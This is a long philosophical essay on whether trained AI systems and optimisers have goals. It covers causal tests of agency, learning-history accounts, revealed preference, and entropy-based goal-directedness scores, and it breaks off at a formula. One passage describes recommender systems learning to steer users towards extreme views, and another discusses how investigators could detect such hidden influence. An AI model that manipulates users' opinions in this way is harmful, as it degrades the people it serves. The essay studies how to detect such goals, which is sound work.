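Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning like the thermostat. Once training stops, the network won't adjust if its actions start to have different effects, so in general the agent is the training process and not the finished network. There are exceptions, and a coding agent may be one. Its weights are usually fixed while people use it, but if a user tells it that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, it will probably stop using that command to make copies. Whether this makes the finished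 network an agent depends on whether we count reading the message as adapting or as applying the same rule to a new input.

Samuel was largely right about thermostats, which get their goal-directedness from the people who make them. But when engineers train a network, the training algorithm does much of the adapting. If someone swaps the effects of the left and right buttons in a video game before training starts, the algorithm will produce a network that presses the other button, even if the engineers never find out about the swap.

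The causal test can also reveal a purpose that designers meant to exclude. Systems that recommend videos or articles may learn to push people towards extreme views, because people with such views click more predictably. Tom Everitt and colleagues had suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, found that whether this works depends on how the model is built. If engineers build it from records of past clicks, its predictions reflect how recommendations have changed people's opinions. If people had reacted differently, the predictions would have been different, and so would the system's choices. By the causal test, the recommender is influencing people in a goal-directed way, although its designers chose the reward to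 prevent that.

### Choosing the variables

The test's results depend on which variables an investigator includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with three people who study the making of a thermometer. The first includes the blueprint, the thermometer and whether its readings are correct. The algorithm labels the blueprint as a decision and correct readings as the goal. The second leaves out the blueprint, so the algorithm labels the thermometer as the decision. The third keeps the blueprint but leaves out the readings, so the thermometer is labelled as the goal.

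Each of these descriptions makes sense, because a designer chooses a blueprint to produce a certain thermometer and wants that thermometer so that people can take correct readings. But it would be wrong to conclude from the third study that the designer wanted a thermometer for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal is relative to the choice of variables, and some researchers argue that all agency is relative in a similar way.

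Leaving out a variable can make a system's goal look narrower than it is. If an investigator of a chess program includes only moves and positions, the widest goal the algorithm can find is a position on the board. An investigator who adds prize money might find that the program's goal is the money, or that the program doesn't respond to money at all. But once the variables are fixed, the experiments determine the result, which can contradict what the investigator expected.

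### Goals that come from learning

The historical version is about what actually happened to a system and not what it would do in other circumstances. Dretske, who thought that the sleeper's robot could acquire meanings of its own, held that a system acts for itself only if it has learned to. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's three conditions:

1. Some internal state of the system goes with a particular feature of its surroundings.
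2. The system learns to behave in a certain way when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state goes with that feature.

A bird that tries pecking at various things may find that red pellets taste good. Its visual system already enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. Learning connects that state to pecking because the state is a sign of red pellets. According to Dretske, the bird now pecks because it thinks there is a red pellet in front of it.

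Butlin thinks these conditions are too broad. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. It developed internal patterns that go with pictures of pandas, and it learned to answer "panda" when those patterns occur because they go with pandas. It therefore meets all three conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. It has a function, but that isn't enough to make it an agent, since a heart also has a function and isn't an agent.

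According to Butlin, AlexNet is not sensitive to the consequences of its outputs. In supervised learning, the system gets the correct answer after each guess, and its guess doesn't affect which picture comes next. A reinforcement learning system gets only a reward, and its actions affect the situation it faces next. To do well, it often has to take actions that earn nothing immediately but make later rewards possible.

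Butlin's main example is DQN, a DeepMind system that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each action, it corrects the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward the system has just received and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new state. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that picking up a key scores nothing but lets the player open a door for 10 points. Suppose also that γ is 0.9, all the estimates start at 0, and each update adds half the formula's result to the estimate. The first time the system opens the door, the formula gives 10, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 5. The next time it picks up the key, the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5,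 so its estimate for picking up the key rises to 2.25, and it has begun to value the key because the key leads to the reward for opening the door.

Butlin argues that this kind of history gives a system a goal, since we can explain its outputs by how they contribute to later reward. The idea comes from biology, where many philosophers hold that a trait's function is whatever effect caused natural selection to preserve it. But not every effect that makes something last is a function. A gas hose may keep leaking because the fumes overcome anyone who tries to fix it, but overcoming people is not the leak's function. Butlin therefore limits the idea to learning and natural selection, and adds the requirement about later reward to distinguish goals from mere functions.

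On this account, a program that plans its moves with a model supplied entirely by its programmers has no goals, because it hasn't learned anything. Shannon's design would therefore not count, but AlphaZero would. A network trained by supervised learning to copy all of DQN's moves would have no goals either, although it would play the same way. The same goes for a language model that has only learned to predict the next word of existing texts, but developers now also use reinforcement learning to train coding agents on tasks with many steps, which is much closer to what Butlin requires. Kenton and colleagues say that a network is not usually an agent once its training has ended, but Butlin says that it still is, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) adds that systems that use a model of their environment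 to search ahead may even act for reasons.

A system's learning history doesn't always settle which goal it has, as the maze with the red doors shows. Dennett would expect such gaps. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan (2021) argues that what selection or learning has selected for may be vague in places but is mostly determinate within quite narrow limits. That seems right about the maze. The system's history leaves open whether it learned to seek doors or red things, which is why researchers worry about goal misgeneralisation, but it rules out the idea that the rewards taught it to seek dead ends.

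### Why learning should count and design should not

Dennett asked Dretske why the link between a system's surroundings, its internal states and its behaviour has to come from learning, since evolution or an engineer could set up the same link. Butlin considers the reply that thermostats would then count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin rightly calls this reply unsatisfying, since it rules out an answer without explaining what is wrong with it.

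A better reply appeals to autonomy. In a widely used AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig call a system autonomous to the extent that it relies on what it has learned rather than on what its designers already knew. Dung treats autonomy in this sense as one dimension of agency, and argues that if most of a system's behaviour was there from the start, its designer is still largely in control of it. A highly autonomous system can develop goals that nobody deliberately gave it, as cats acquire new preferences during their lives. By this standard AlphaZero is more autonomous than AlphaGo, because AlphaZero learned from its own games, while AlphaGo began by learning from games people had played.

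Autonomy explains why learning matters when we ask whose goal a system has. Someone who writes every rule of a program has at least seen each rule, while someone who trains a network may know as little about its workings as Turing's ignorant teacher. But the trained system is mainly independent in what it knows. It could learn everything it knows about the world and still have a goal that someone else chose. AlphaZero, for example, worked out for itself how to win, but its designers decided that it would get +1 for winning.

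Autonomy does not fully answer Dennett either. If a programmer worked out an exact copy of AlphaZero's weights by hand, the copy would have no goal of winning on the historical account, just as an accidental duplicate would have none on the design-intention account. Butlin accepts this kind of result, and says that an exact replica of a person that formed by chance in a swamp would not be an agent at first. He also argues that a theory based only on a system's present workings would struggle to explain why DQN is an agent and AlexNet is not, since neither does much reasoning before it produces an output.

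The causal account avoids the problem by treating learning and design alike. If the rules of chess had been different, the training algorithm and the patient programmer would both have produced different weights. In both cases, the process that made the program adapts to what its moves achieve, but the finished weights do not adapt by themselves.

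## Whether the goal ascribed changes with the list of options

To infer a goal from what a system does, we also have to decide what else it could have done. We learn very little about a person from seeing them take the stairs if there was no lift. The goal we ascribe to a system may therefore depend on which options we think it had, and perhaps it changes whenever the list of options does. That would seem to support the middle reading, that a goal has no content beyond choices among the permitted options.

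Economists faced this problem before AI researchers did, because they routinely infer what people want from what they choose.

### Reading preferences off choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed that economics drop utility, which many of his colleagues thought nobody could measure, and work only from the choices people make. His proposal grew into revealed preference theory. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) identifies the theory's core as the view that preferences are just patterns in choices. On this view, saying that someone prefers tea to coffee means that she would choose tea in certain circumstances where she could also have coffee.

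In Beck's example, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. An economist who lists her options as "eat wasabi" and "eat nothing" will conclude that she likes wasabi, and will probably mispredict what she does next time. If the first option is instead "eat what looks like avocado", the economist will conclude from the same choice that she likes avocado.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2020) accepts that economists need "a limited mentalism" about options. They have to consider some of what people believe to say what the options are, but she argues that they can still treat preferences as patterns of behaviour. According to Beck, Thoma requires the description of an option to fit what the person believes about her possible actions and their consequences, and to include any feature the person perceives that would affect her choice.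 The flavour of the paste therefore belongs in the description of Sam's options, but the colour of the spoon probably doesn't.

Beck objects that the second condition reintroduces preferences. The obvious explanation for a feature affecting someone's choice is that she cares about it, so an economist who sorts features this way is using information about her preferences. Thoma could reply that an experiment can show that the flavour makes a difference without showing why. Even so, the economist can't write the list before learning what matters to Sam, because deciding what belongs on it is part of learning that.

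Another of Thoma's examples shows how a list of options can leave out something important. A woman drinks coffee because she likes the taste, but drinks tea before an important meeting to stay calm. Beck imagines an economist who observes her only on days without meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea will fit everything the economist sees, but will wrongly predict coffee before her next important meeting. Beck argues that this function misdescribes whatever produces her choices, even while it fits all those observed so far.

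Economists expect a preference to apply beyond the options they have observed. In a passage that Beck quotes, Bernheim and Rangel describe the usual method as estimating a utility function from choices among some options, then using it to predict choices among others. This would make little sense if the preference applied only to the first set. Someone who holds the middle reading could say that the goal is limited to the economist's larger set instead, but the economist picked that set to make predictions, and nobody gave it to the person as their options.

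### How a longer menu can reverse a choice

Economists often assume that someone who picks an item from a menu will still pick it after other items are removed. They call this contraction consistency, and sensible people violate it. Suppose a host offers a guest a small slice of cake and a medium one, and the guest politely takes the small one. If the host also puts out a large slice, the guest takes the medium one. Adding the large slice reverses the guest's choice between the other two.

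A menu can also provide information. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant may choose chicken over steak, then switch to steak on learning that the kitchen also serves frogs' legs, because a chef who can cook those can probably cook a steak well.

Neither person's goal seems to have changed. The guest wanted as much cake as good manners allowed, and the diner wanted a good meal. The economist Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we can't tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something external to them, such as objectives, values or norms. The guest's two choices look contradictory until we know about politeness, which isn't one of the options on either menu.

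The usual repair is to describe the options more fully. Taking the medium slice is rude when it is the largest but not when there is a larger one, so we can list these as two different options, and the guest's choices are then consistent. However, if we listed every slice on every occasion as a new option, the choices of someone who rolled dice would be consistent too. We therefore need a reason to think that a difference between two options matters to the person. Beck found much the same difficulty in Thoma's second condition.

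Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, adds that people may care about how a choice comes about, including who makes it. The guest might be delighted with the large slice if the host served it. People may also have to choose before they have made up their minds, in which case the choice doesn't reveal a settled preference. Shannon's chess program nearly always has to choose a move this way, because it can't finish its search.

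Such a program scores each position separately, so unlike the dinner guest's ranking, its ranking of thirty legal moves can't change when a thirty-first is added. If it always plays the highest-scoring move, it will satisfy contraction consistency, apart from ties. A trained network that takes in the whole list of options at once might not, because it doesn't have to score them separately. If its choice between two options changes when a third appears, it may have a goal that refers to the whole menu, as the guest does, or it may have learned something from the menu, as the diner did.

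### Values in the way an agent divides its options

People also draw up lists of options for themselves. Someone planning a free day might ask "should I work or relax?" or "should I stay home or go somewhere?", and might do different things depending on the question. Reinforcement learning researchers call this division of the world into situations and actions a state space. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz (2024) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that, for creatures like us, the state space is part of what we value.

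Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "should I have meat or dairy?" If she asked instead whether to have something spicy, she might eat a different lunch. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent, because she has given up her old values in one sense but still holds them in another.

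We might prefer to say that Masha's question is a leftover from values she used to have. Aronowitz considers this kind of explanation with the help of some imaginary robots in hedge mazes. One trims the hedges, one finds its way out and one clears obstacles from the paths. Each of them needs a different simplified picture of the same maze. The first has to represent the height of the hedges, while the second can manage with a floor plan. A designer who knows a robot's job can compare possible pictures by calculating

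value of a picture = expected utility of the best plan made with it − cost of using it

We could probably guess each robot's job from its picture of the maze. But the designer derived that picture from the reward, so Aronowitz accepts that we find the robot's values only in the reward.

Aronowitz thinks people are different because their ways of dividing the world have sources other than what they find rewarding. In one study she cites, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when a moving figure changed direction, which is where French tends to use a new verb. Nobody could have predicted this difference from what each person found rewarding. If people's divisions come partly from other sources, but we can still learn something from them about what matters to people, and they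 affect what people do, she sees no good reason to treat them as a mere reflection of people's values.

The evidence for this is uneven. French speakers' judgements about where one event ends and another begins seem only distantly related to anything they value. Masha's case involves values much more directly, but Aronowitz says she could find no research on whether people's past values persist in how they divide their options.

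Aronowitz's other main example bears more directly on whether a list of options limits a goal. Hamza always picks the option that is best for birds. When he buys windows, he divides them into single-pane and double-pane, and chooses double because they are slightly better for birds on average. He knows that a visible coating makes a far bigger difference, but he doesn't use this when he plans. On the ordinary view, Hamza values birds and has planned badly. Aronowitz says that if he regularly fails to draw distinctions that matter to birds, he is ambivalent about birds.

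On either view, Hamza's concern for birds extends beyond the two options he considered. We can say he did badly by his own standards only because a coated window, which he never considered, would have been better by those standards. Even if dividing up the options is part of valuing, the division doesn't limit what someone values.

The division is also Hamza's own. Aronowitz doesn't apply her conclusion to ideal agents, or to systems like the maze robots, whose designers derive the division from the reward. It could apply to a machine that gets its division of the world from somewhere else, provided that division is evidence of what the machine values. A language model that learned its categories from human writing would be a more promising candidate than a game program that divides the screen into pixels.

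### Scoring a mouse

Thoma, Sen and Aronowitz show that the options matter, but do not show how much. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from Dennett's idea that we may ascribe a goal when it helps us predict behaviour, and turn it into a score. We can then change the list of options and measure how the score changes.

Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness. To calculate it, an investigator first picks a possible goal, in the form of a utility function. The next step is to imagine a whole range of creatures that pursue this goal with different amounts of skill. When there is only one decision to make, each of them chooses an option with probability

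P(option) = exp(β × value of option) / Σ exp(β × value of each option)

The number β measures how reliable the creature is. At β = 0 it chooses completely at random, and as β increases it chooses the best option more and more often. (A negative β describes a creature that tends to choose the worst.) The investigator finds the β that best predicts what the real system does, and compares this prediction with a uniform guess, which gives every option the same chance:

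score = average log P(actual choice) − log(1/|dom(D)|)

Here |dom(D)| is the number of options, and the logarithms are natural. A score of 0 means the proposed goal predicts the system no better than a uniform guess does.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees a piece of cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. The best prediction comes from an imaginary mouse that also gets the cheese 80 percent of the time, for which β is log 2. The average log-probability is then

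0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

A uniform guess gives log ½, or −0.69, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, modelling it as a perfectly reliable cheese-seeker gives its choice probability 1. The average log-probability is then 0 and the score is 0.69, the highest possible with two options.

Doubling every utility value doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same predictions. Utility has no natural unit, so the score shouldn't depend on whether we give a piece of cheese a value of 1 or 2.

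We can use the same formula to see what happens when an experimenter adds a third option. In every row below, the mouse takes the original cheese every time.

| Values of the options (the mouse always takes the first) | Best available prediction of its choice | Score |
|---|---|---|
| +1, −1 | 100% | 0.69 |
| +1, −1, −1 | 100% | 1.10 |
| +1, −1, +1 | 50% | 0.41 |
| +1, −1, +3 | 33% | 0 |

Adding a third option worth −1 gives the mouse another way to miss the cheese. A uniform guess about the mouse's choice would now be right only a third of the time, so going to the cheese every time is stronger evidence that the mouse is trying to reach it. The score rises to log 3, or 1.10.

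If the third option is worth +1, perhaps because it holds an equally good piece of cheese, a perfect cheese-seeker has no reason to favour either piece and would take each half the time. Assuming that the mouse seeks cheese then predicts that it will avoid the empty option, but not that it will always choose the same piece, so the score falls to log ½ − log ⅓, or 0.41.

The score of 0 in the last row is more surprising. The three options have an average value of (1 − 1 + 3) / 3 = 1, which is what the mouse gets, so a mouse that chose at random would do equally well on average. Raising β above 0 makes the +3 option more likely, and lowering it below 0 makes the −1 option more likely. Either change makes the option the mouse actually takes less likely, so the best prediction is the uniform guess, with β = 0, which gives a score of 0.

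If the third option is worth +5, the score rises again, to 0.04, because the mouse now does worse than random and a slightly negative β predicts it best. MacDermott and colleagues let a system that reliably gets the worst outcome score as highly as one that reliably gets the best, since neither result is likely to be an accident. They mention that researchers who dislike this could give such systems a negative score.

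### What changes when the score changes

Despite these results, the mouse may be just as goal-directed when better cheese appears. The utility function is a hypothesis about the mouse, and the third option is a new test of it. If the mouse ignores something supposedly worth +3, it probably wants that thing less than we assumed. Another utility function, which values the original cheese above both alternatives, predicts the mouse's behaviour perfectly and scores 1.10.

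MacDermott and colleagues also define a version of the measure for when the goal is unknown, which searches a range of utility functions for the one with the highest score. They tested both versions on a simulated agent that had to cross a small grid without letting the wind blow it off a cliff. As they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, the agent's score for the official reward fell, but its score on the unknown-goal version stayed high. The agent was heading for the nearest rewarded squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the official one did.

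Extra options can also help us choose between two goals that used to fit equally well. If the cheese is yellow and the only alternative is an empty corner, "it wants cheese" and "it wants something yellow" both score 0.69. If we then add a lemon, the mouse ignores it and still takes the cheese. The lemon is worth −1 to a mouse that wants cheese and +1 to a mouse that wants something yellow, so the first hypothesis now scores 1.10 and the second only 0.41. The goal we should ascribe has become more specific, although the mouse hasn't changed.

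Scores from different lists are hard to compare, because the maximum for each decision is the natural logarithm of the number of options. The maximum is 3.40 for a chess program choosing among 30 legal moves and 8.45 for AlphaZero's full set of 4,672 outputs, most of which would be illegal in any given position. A program that always plays the one best move could get either score, depending on whether we list the illegal moves and count them as bad outcomes. The score measures how much evidence a choice provides relative to the listed options, not whether one program pursues winning more strongly than another.

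### Goals that a system cannot affect

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. If nothing a mouse does changes its chance of getting cheese, every option has the same expected value. A mouse pursuing cheese would then choose at random, however skilled it was, so we can't predict its behaviour any better by assuming that it wants cheese than by guessing uniformly.

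They present this as a desirable property because, they say, a system can never be goal-directed towards something it can't affect. This seems too strong for goals in general. A football supporter watching a match on television wants her team to win, although nothing she does will help. Elsewhere in the paper they are more cautious, saying that the score measures evidence and that a lack of evidence "does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness". That fits the supporter much better, since she wants her team to win even though we can't learn which team it is from where she chooses to sit.

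Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, make the opposite criticism of the idea. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is an equally good way of getting it, so a mouse wandering around looks the same as one searching for cheese as well as possible. They argue that, unless the definition is qualified, any system is goal-directed towards everything beyond its influence. In another of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. The formula still gives a score of 0 in such cases, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal.

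The zero result therefore gives little support to the view that a chess program's goal is limited to what happens on the board. The program can affect who wins, so ascribing to it the goal of winning can score well. Whether that goal would include winning by bribery doesn't affect the score until the program can offer a bribe.

Another of the paper's theorems implies that the measure could easily make a goal look narrow. Suppose a system's actions affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, if any utility function over each outcome is allowed, the system will score at least as highly for the intermediate outcome as for the distant one. If a chess program can affect the prize money only through the final position on the board, it must look at least as goal-directed towards the position as towards the money. At the extreme, any system that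 always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for producing its own outputs.

A high score for a goal within the space of chess moves is therefore no reason to think that the goal is limited to that space, because the measure would give the same result if the program's goal also included the money. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator would have to break the link between the position and the money, as in the causal experiments that Kenton and colleagues proposed.

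### Why behaviour fits too many goals

If we try enough utility functions, we can make almost anything look goal-directed. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, describe a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C, and we could say that doing so is its goal. We could even say that a rock's goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock. They also cite an old result from research on inferring rewards from behaviour: a reward of zero for everything is consistent with whatever a system does, because no action is a mistake if all outcomes are equally good.

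Researchers say that many rewards can fit the same behaviour, so they need a further principle to choose among them. MacDermott and colleagues require a goal to predict behaviour better than a uniform guess does, which rules out the reward that is zero everywhere. They also recommend excluding a system's own outputs from its possible goals. Otherwise, a language model could get a high score for wanting to write exactly what it wrote.

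Other researchers have chosen different principles. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) describes earlier work by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, who calculated the probability that a system is an "agent", which pursues a utility function, rather than a "device", which only responds to its inputs. According to MacDermott and colleagues, this method gave more weight to simpler utility functions and allowed for agents that sometimes act at random.

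The choice of rival hypothesis can affect the result. Bennett's thermostat would do well in a comparison with chance but much less well in a comparison with a device, because a single switch explains its behaviour.

Xu and Rivera instead compare two people, one who picks a goal at random and finds a nearly optimal way of pursuing it, and another who picks behaviour at random. A system's score is the first person's probability of ending up with the behaviour we see, divided by the second's. Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small artificial environments, solved half of them for random goals, and trained a classifier to tell the solutions from random behaviour. The most useful feature was whether the system stayed where it was, which random behaviour did more often.

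Calculating this score doesn't require knowing what the designers wanted, but the score depends on which goals Xu and Rivera include and how likely they make each one. If most of the random goals had rewarded staying still, an inactive system would probably have looked much more goal-directed.

### Choosing a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that all measurements of agency are relative to choices like these. They start from an account of agency with four conditions, each of which, they argue, requires an independent commitment. Together, these commitments make up a "reference frame".

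- The first commitment is a boundary between the system and its surroundings. When a person uses a stick, for example, we can count the stick as part of the person or part of the world.
- The second is a way of deciding whether the system is the source of its own actions. A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over doesn't seem to be, but to test this we have to choose which causes and effects to include.
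- The third is a principle for distinguishing meaningful goals from trivial ones like the rock's.
- The fourth is a decision about which changes count as adapting. A program that gives different answers to different questions, but always the same answer to the same question, is adaptive by one standard and fixed by another.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a precise definition of frames to future work. They call the choice of frame "arbitrary", which suggests that no frame is better than another. But they also suggest that researchers could select frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour. If that works, the choice isn't arbitrary in the ordinary sense.

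The mouse's score is relative in the way that speed is. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving at 150 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Both measurements are correct, and neither depends on anyone's opinion. We may also have good reason to prefer one, such as wanting to know when the passenger will reach Edinburgh. Similarly, once we have fixed the mouse's options, their values and the rival hypothesis, we can calculate its score by arithmetic, and we can be wrong about it.

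Rajcic and Søgaard are more sceptical, and argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because a score describes how well a formal model fits a system rather than a property of the system itself. Their main reason is that we can always describe a goal in more detail. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or something to eat. It may want the cheese now or be equally happy to have it tomorrow. A tennis player may be trying to win, or to win by a certain margin. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that we can tell such goals apart in general without precise definitions, which would be impractical outside simple examples.

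As the lemon shows, each new option may rule out some descriptions of the goal, but no list rules out all of them. This is a good reason to be modest about the details. Still, if a mouse heads for the cheese every time, "it wants cheese" is a better description than "it wants to avoid cheese", whatever sensible list of options it is given.

Their second reason is that other agents make the calculation much harder. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and a mouse that turns away might be bluffing or might just have a poor sense of smell. The amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical problem for measuring AI systems that deal with people and with each other. But it shows only that the answer is hard to calculate, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that something may exist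 even if we can't measure it with a given model.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help identify its goals. They trained up to 1,000 neural networks, each on one of two simple tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network, because very different weights can serve the same goal. They admit that the classifiers might have been inadequate. The networks were also tiny, and sorting points into two groups is barely a goal, so we can infer little from the experiment about what researchers might find inside a coding agent.

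Rajcic and Søgaard propose that researchers stop looking for specific goals and instead watch how systems behave in realistic simulations. This would avoid some of the problems with definitions, but someone would still have to build the simulation and decide what the systems in it can do. For example, a simulated chess program that can't contact its opponent will never try to bribe them. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, as long as researchers are open about their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

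Even if no measure is objective, it doesn't follow that a system's goals are limited to the options its designers gave it. This mistake is easy to make because "frame" has two senses. Müller and Cannon use it for the bounded problem within which a chess program looks for moves, which limits what the program can consider. Abel and colleagues use it for a set of commitments that an investigator makes in order to judge the program. Those commitments belong to the investigator, who may be the designer, a rival company or a government inspector.

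An investigator can use the designers' list of options when ascribing goals to an optimiser, but often has good reason not to. MacDermott and colleagues imagine someone who suspects a recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences but doesn't know in what way. To check, the investigator has to see whether any goal involving those preferences predicts the system's recommendations, even if the designers listed only articles and clicks.

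## Whether a search can yield what its designer did not supply

Somebody had to define the set that an optimiser searches, whichever list of options an investigator uses. One might conclude that the optimiser can return only what its designer put in that set. Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine could originate nothing is an early version of this idea. Later writers have tried to make it exact, mostly by treating what a designer supplies as a quantity of information.

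### Ashby at the Macy conference

In March 1952, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. He raised the question at the ninth Macy conference, part of a series held between 1946 and 1953 at which mathematicians, engineers, psychiatrists and anthropologists discussed feedback and communication.

Ashby wanted a machine that would win by evaluating positions better than its designer could, not by examining more of them than a person can. If the designer could look only three moves ahead, Ashby wanted the machine to look only three moves ahead too. He thought that a machine couldn't win this way if it merely chose among moves its designer had supplied, because it would then have the designer's limits. But he argued that the designer's skill would no longer limit a machine that drew variations from a random source, tried them out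 and kept the ones that worked.

Two of the engineers present, Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner, objected that randomness adds no information. Bigelow had worked with Wiener on anti-aircraft prediction, and Wiesner was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They also rejected Ashby's separation of analysis from strategy, arguing that a limit on how far a machine can analyse a game equally limits its strategy.

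A table of random numbers contains nothing about chess, but in Ashby's scheme the information comes from the selection. Suppose a machine tries 1,024 random ways of scoring positions and keeps the one that wins the most games. Picking one of 1,024 candidates takes 10 bits of information, the equivalent of ten yes-or-no answers. The designer didn't know any of those answers, and the machine got them by playing.

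Ashby developed this point in an article published the same year. An editor's introduction in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of his collected papers, summarises his argument that a machine able to use information from its own experience may eventually show "more design" than its designer put in. The true designer is then the builder and the environment that sends the machine information, taken together.

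The objection about strategy is also partly right, because good strategy depends on analysis. With a perfect scoring function, Shannon's program could play perfectly while looking only one move ahead, but finding that function would take an enormous amount of analysis. However, the designer doesn't have to do the analysis behind a good strategy, and the machine doesn't have to do it during the game. AlphaZero learned from the games it played in training, and what it learned affects how it judges every later position.

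### How a small choice can control a large one

In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), Ashby tried to show how people of ordinary ability could build a machine that solves problems too hard for them. He began by arguing that answers are easy to produce. A child who doodles for long enough will write down a correct equation. Ashby's example had 13 symbols, which 73 binary digits are enough to encode if each symbol is one of 50 letters and signs. An air molecule turns left or right at each collision, so its path can be read as a string of binary digits. Ashby calculated that the paths of the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce the equation's digits more than 100,000 times a second.

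The air spells out false equations just as often. On Ashby's account, a mathematician is someone who can reject these. He observed that a child who learns some mathematics writes fewer equations, because they stop writing the wrong ones.

Solving a problem is therefore a matter of selection, and Ashby considered the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select. He compared it to a medieval engineer's belief that no machine could put out more work than a man puts in. A stoker shovelling coal into a furnace can keep a whole factory running, because his small effort releases the much larger energy of the coal. Similarly, once a gardener has chosen a sieve, it separates thousands of stones from the soil without his having to pick out any of them.

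Ashby quantified the effect with the example of a telephone call. He wants a plumber and knows of only two, Brown and Green, so choosing Green is a one-bit selection. His secretary then looks up Green's number, which also selects Green, but from the 50,000 numbers in the directory. That is a selection of log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits.

Ashby had also built a machine that worked this way. The Homeostat consisted of four connected boxes, each with a needle that could drift away from the centre. When the needles did not settle, the machine changed its internal connections, trying settings from a table of random numbers until it became stable. Ashby had provided about 300,000 combinations without working out which would make the machine stable. A critic could say that Ashby supplied all the variety, since he supplied the table. He answered that a designer could replace the table with a noisy vacuum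 tube, which never runs out of new settings.

In the telephone call example, the secretary could find Green's number even though Ashby didn't know it, so his knowledge didn't limit the search. But Ashby chose whom to look for. If the secretary does the job properly, the search gives him a means he lacked without changing his goal.

Ashby recognised that a search through every combination could take far too long. A problem with 1,000 parts and 100 possible settings for each has 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. If each part can be judged separately, 100,000 trials are enough, which would take a little over a day at one trial a second. Most real problems fall between these two cases. Whether a machine can solve them depends on how much structure they have and whether its search method takes advantage of that structure.

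### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

A theorem from 1997 makes this dependence on structure precise. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider a finite set of candidates, X, and a finite set of possible scores, Y. A problem is a function f that gives each candidate a score, so there are |Y| to the power |X| possible problems. An algorithm examines candidates one at a time and can use the scores it has already seen to decide where to look next. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, and any number m of different candidates examined,

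Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where d is the list of scores found, in order, and each sum runs over every possible f. Averaged over all problems, every algorithm is therefore equally likely to find any given list of scores. It follows that all algorithms have the same average performance, however we measure performance from those scores.

Three boxes can each be empty or contain a coin, so there are eight ways to fill them. Someone who may open two boxes will find at least one coin in six of the eight cases, whichever boxes they choose and even if they use the contents of the first to choose the second. No strategy improves on this, because the contents of one box give no clue about the others. But someone who knows that exactly one box contains a coin, and that it is never the left-hand one, can always find it by opening the other two.

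The theorem counts only distinct candidates, so an algorithm loses nothing by revisiting old ones. It doesn't account for running time, and it leaves out methods such as branch and bound, which rule out groups of candidates by using what is known about partial solutions. Most importantly, it gives every possible function equal weight. Under that assumption, someone looking for the highest point on a landscape would do as well on average by walking downhill as by walking uphill.

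In a real landscape, a point one step from a summit is usually high too. Most of the functions in Wolpert and Macready's average have no such pattern. Their theorem is therefore compatible with search working, and implies that an algorithm that reliably beats random search must suit the problems it is solving. The theorem leaves open where that fit came from and whether the designer knew about it.

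### Dembski and Marks on built-in information

William Dembski, a mathematician and a leading defender of intelligent design, and the engineer Robert Marks draw a stronger conclusion. They argue that a successful search returns only information that someone or something had already built into it. If a blind search finds a target with probability p and a better one finds it with probability q, they call the difference active information:

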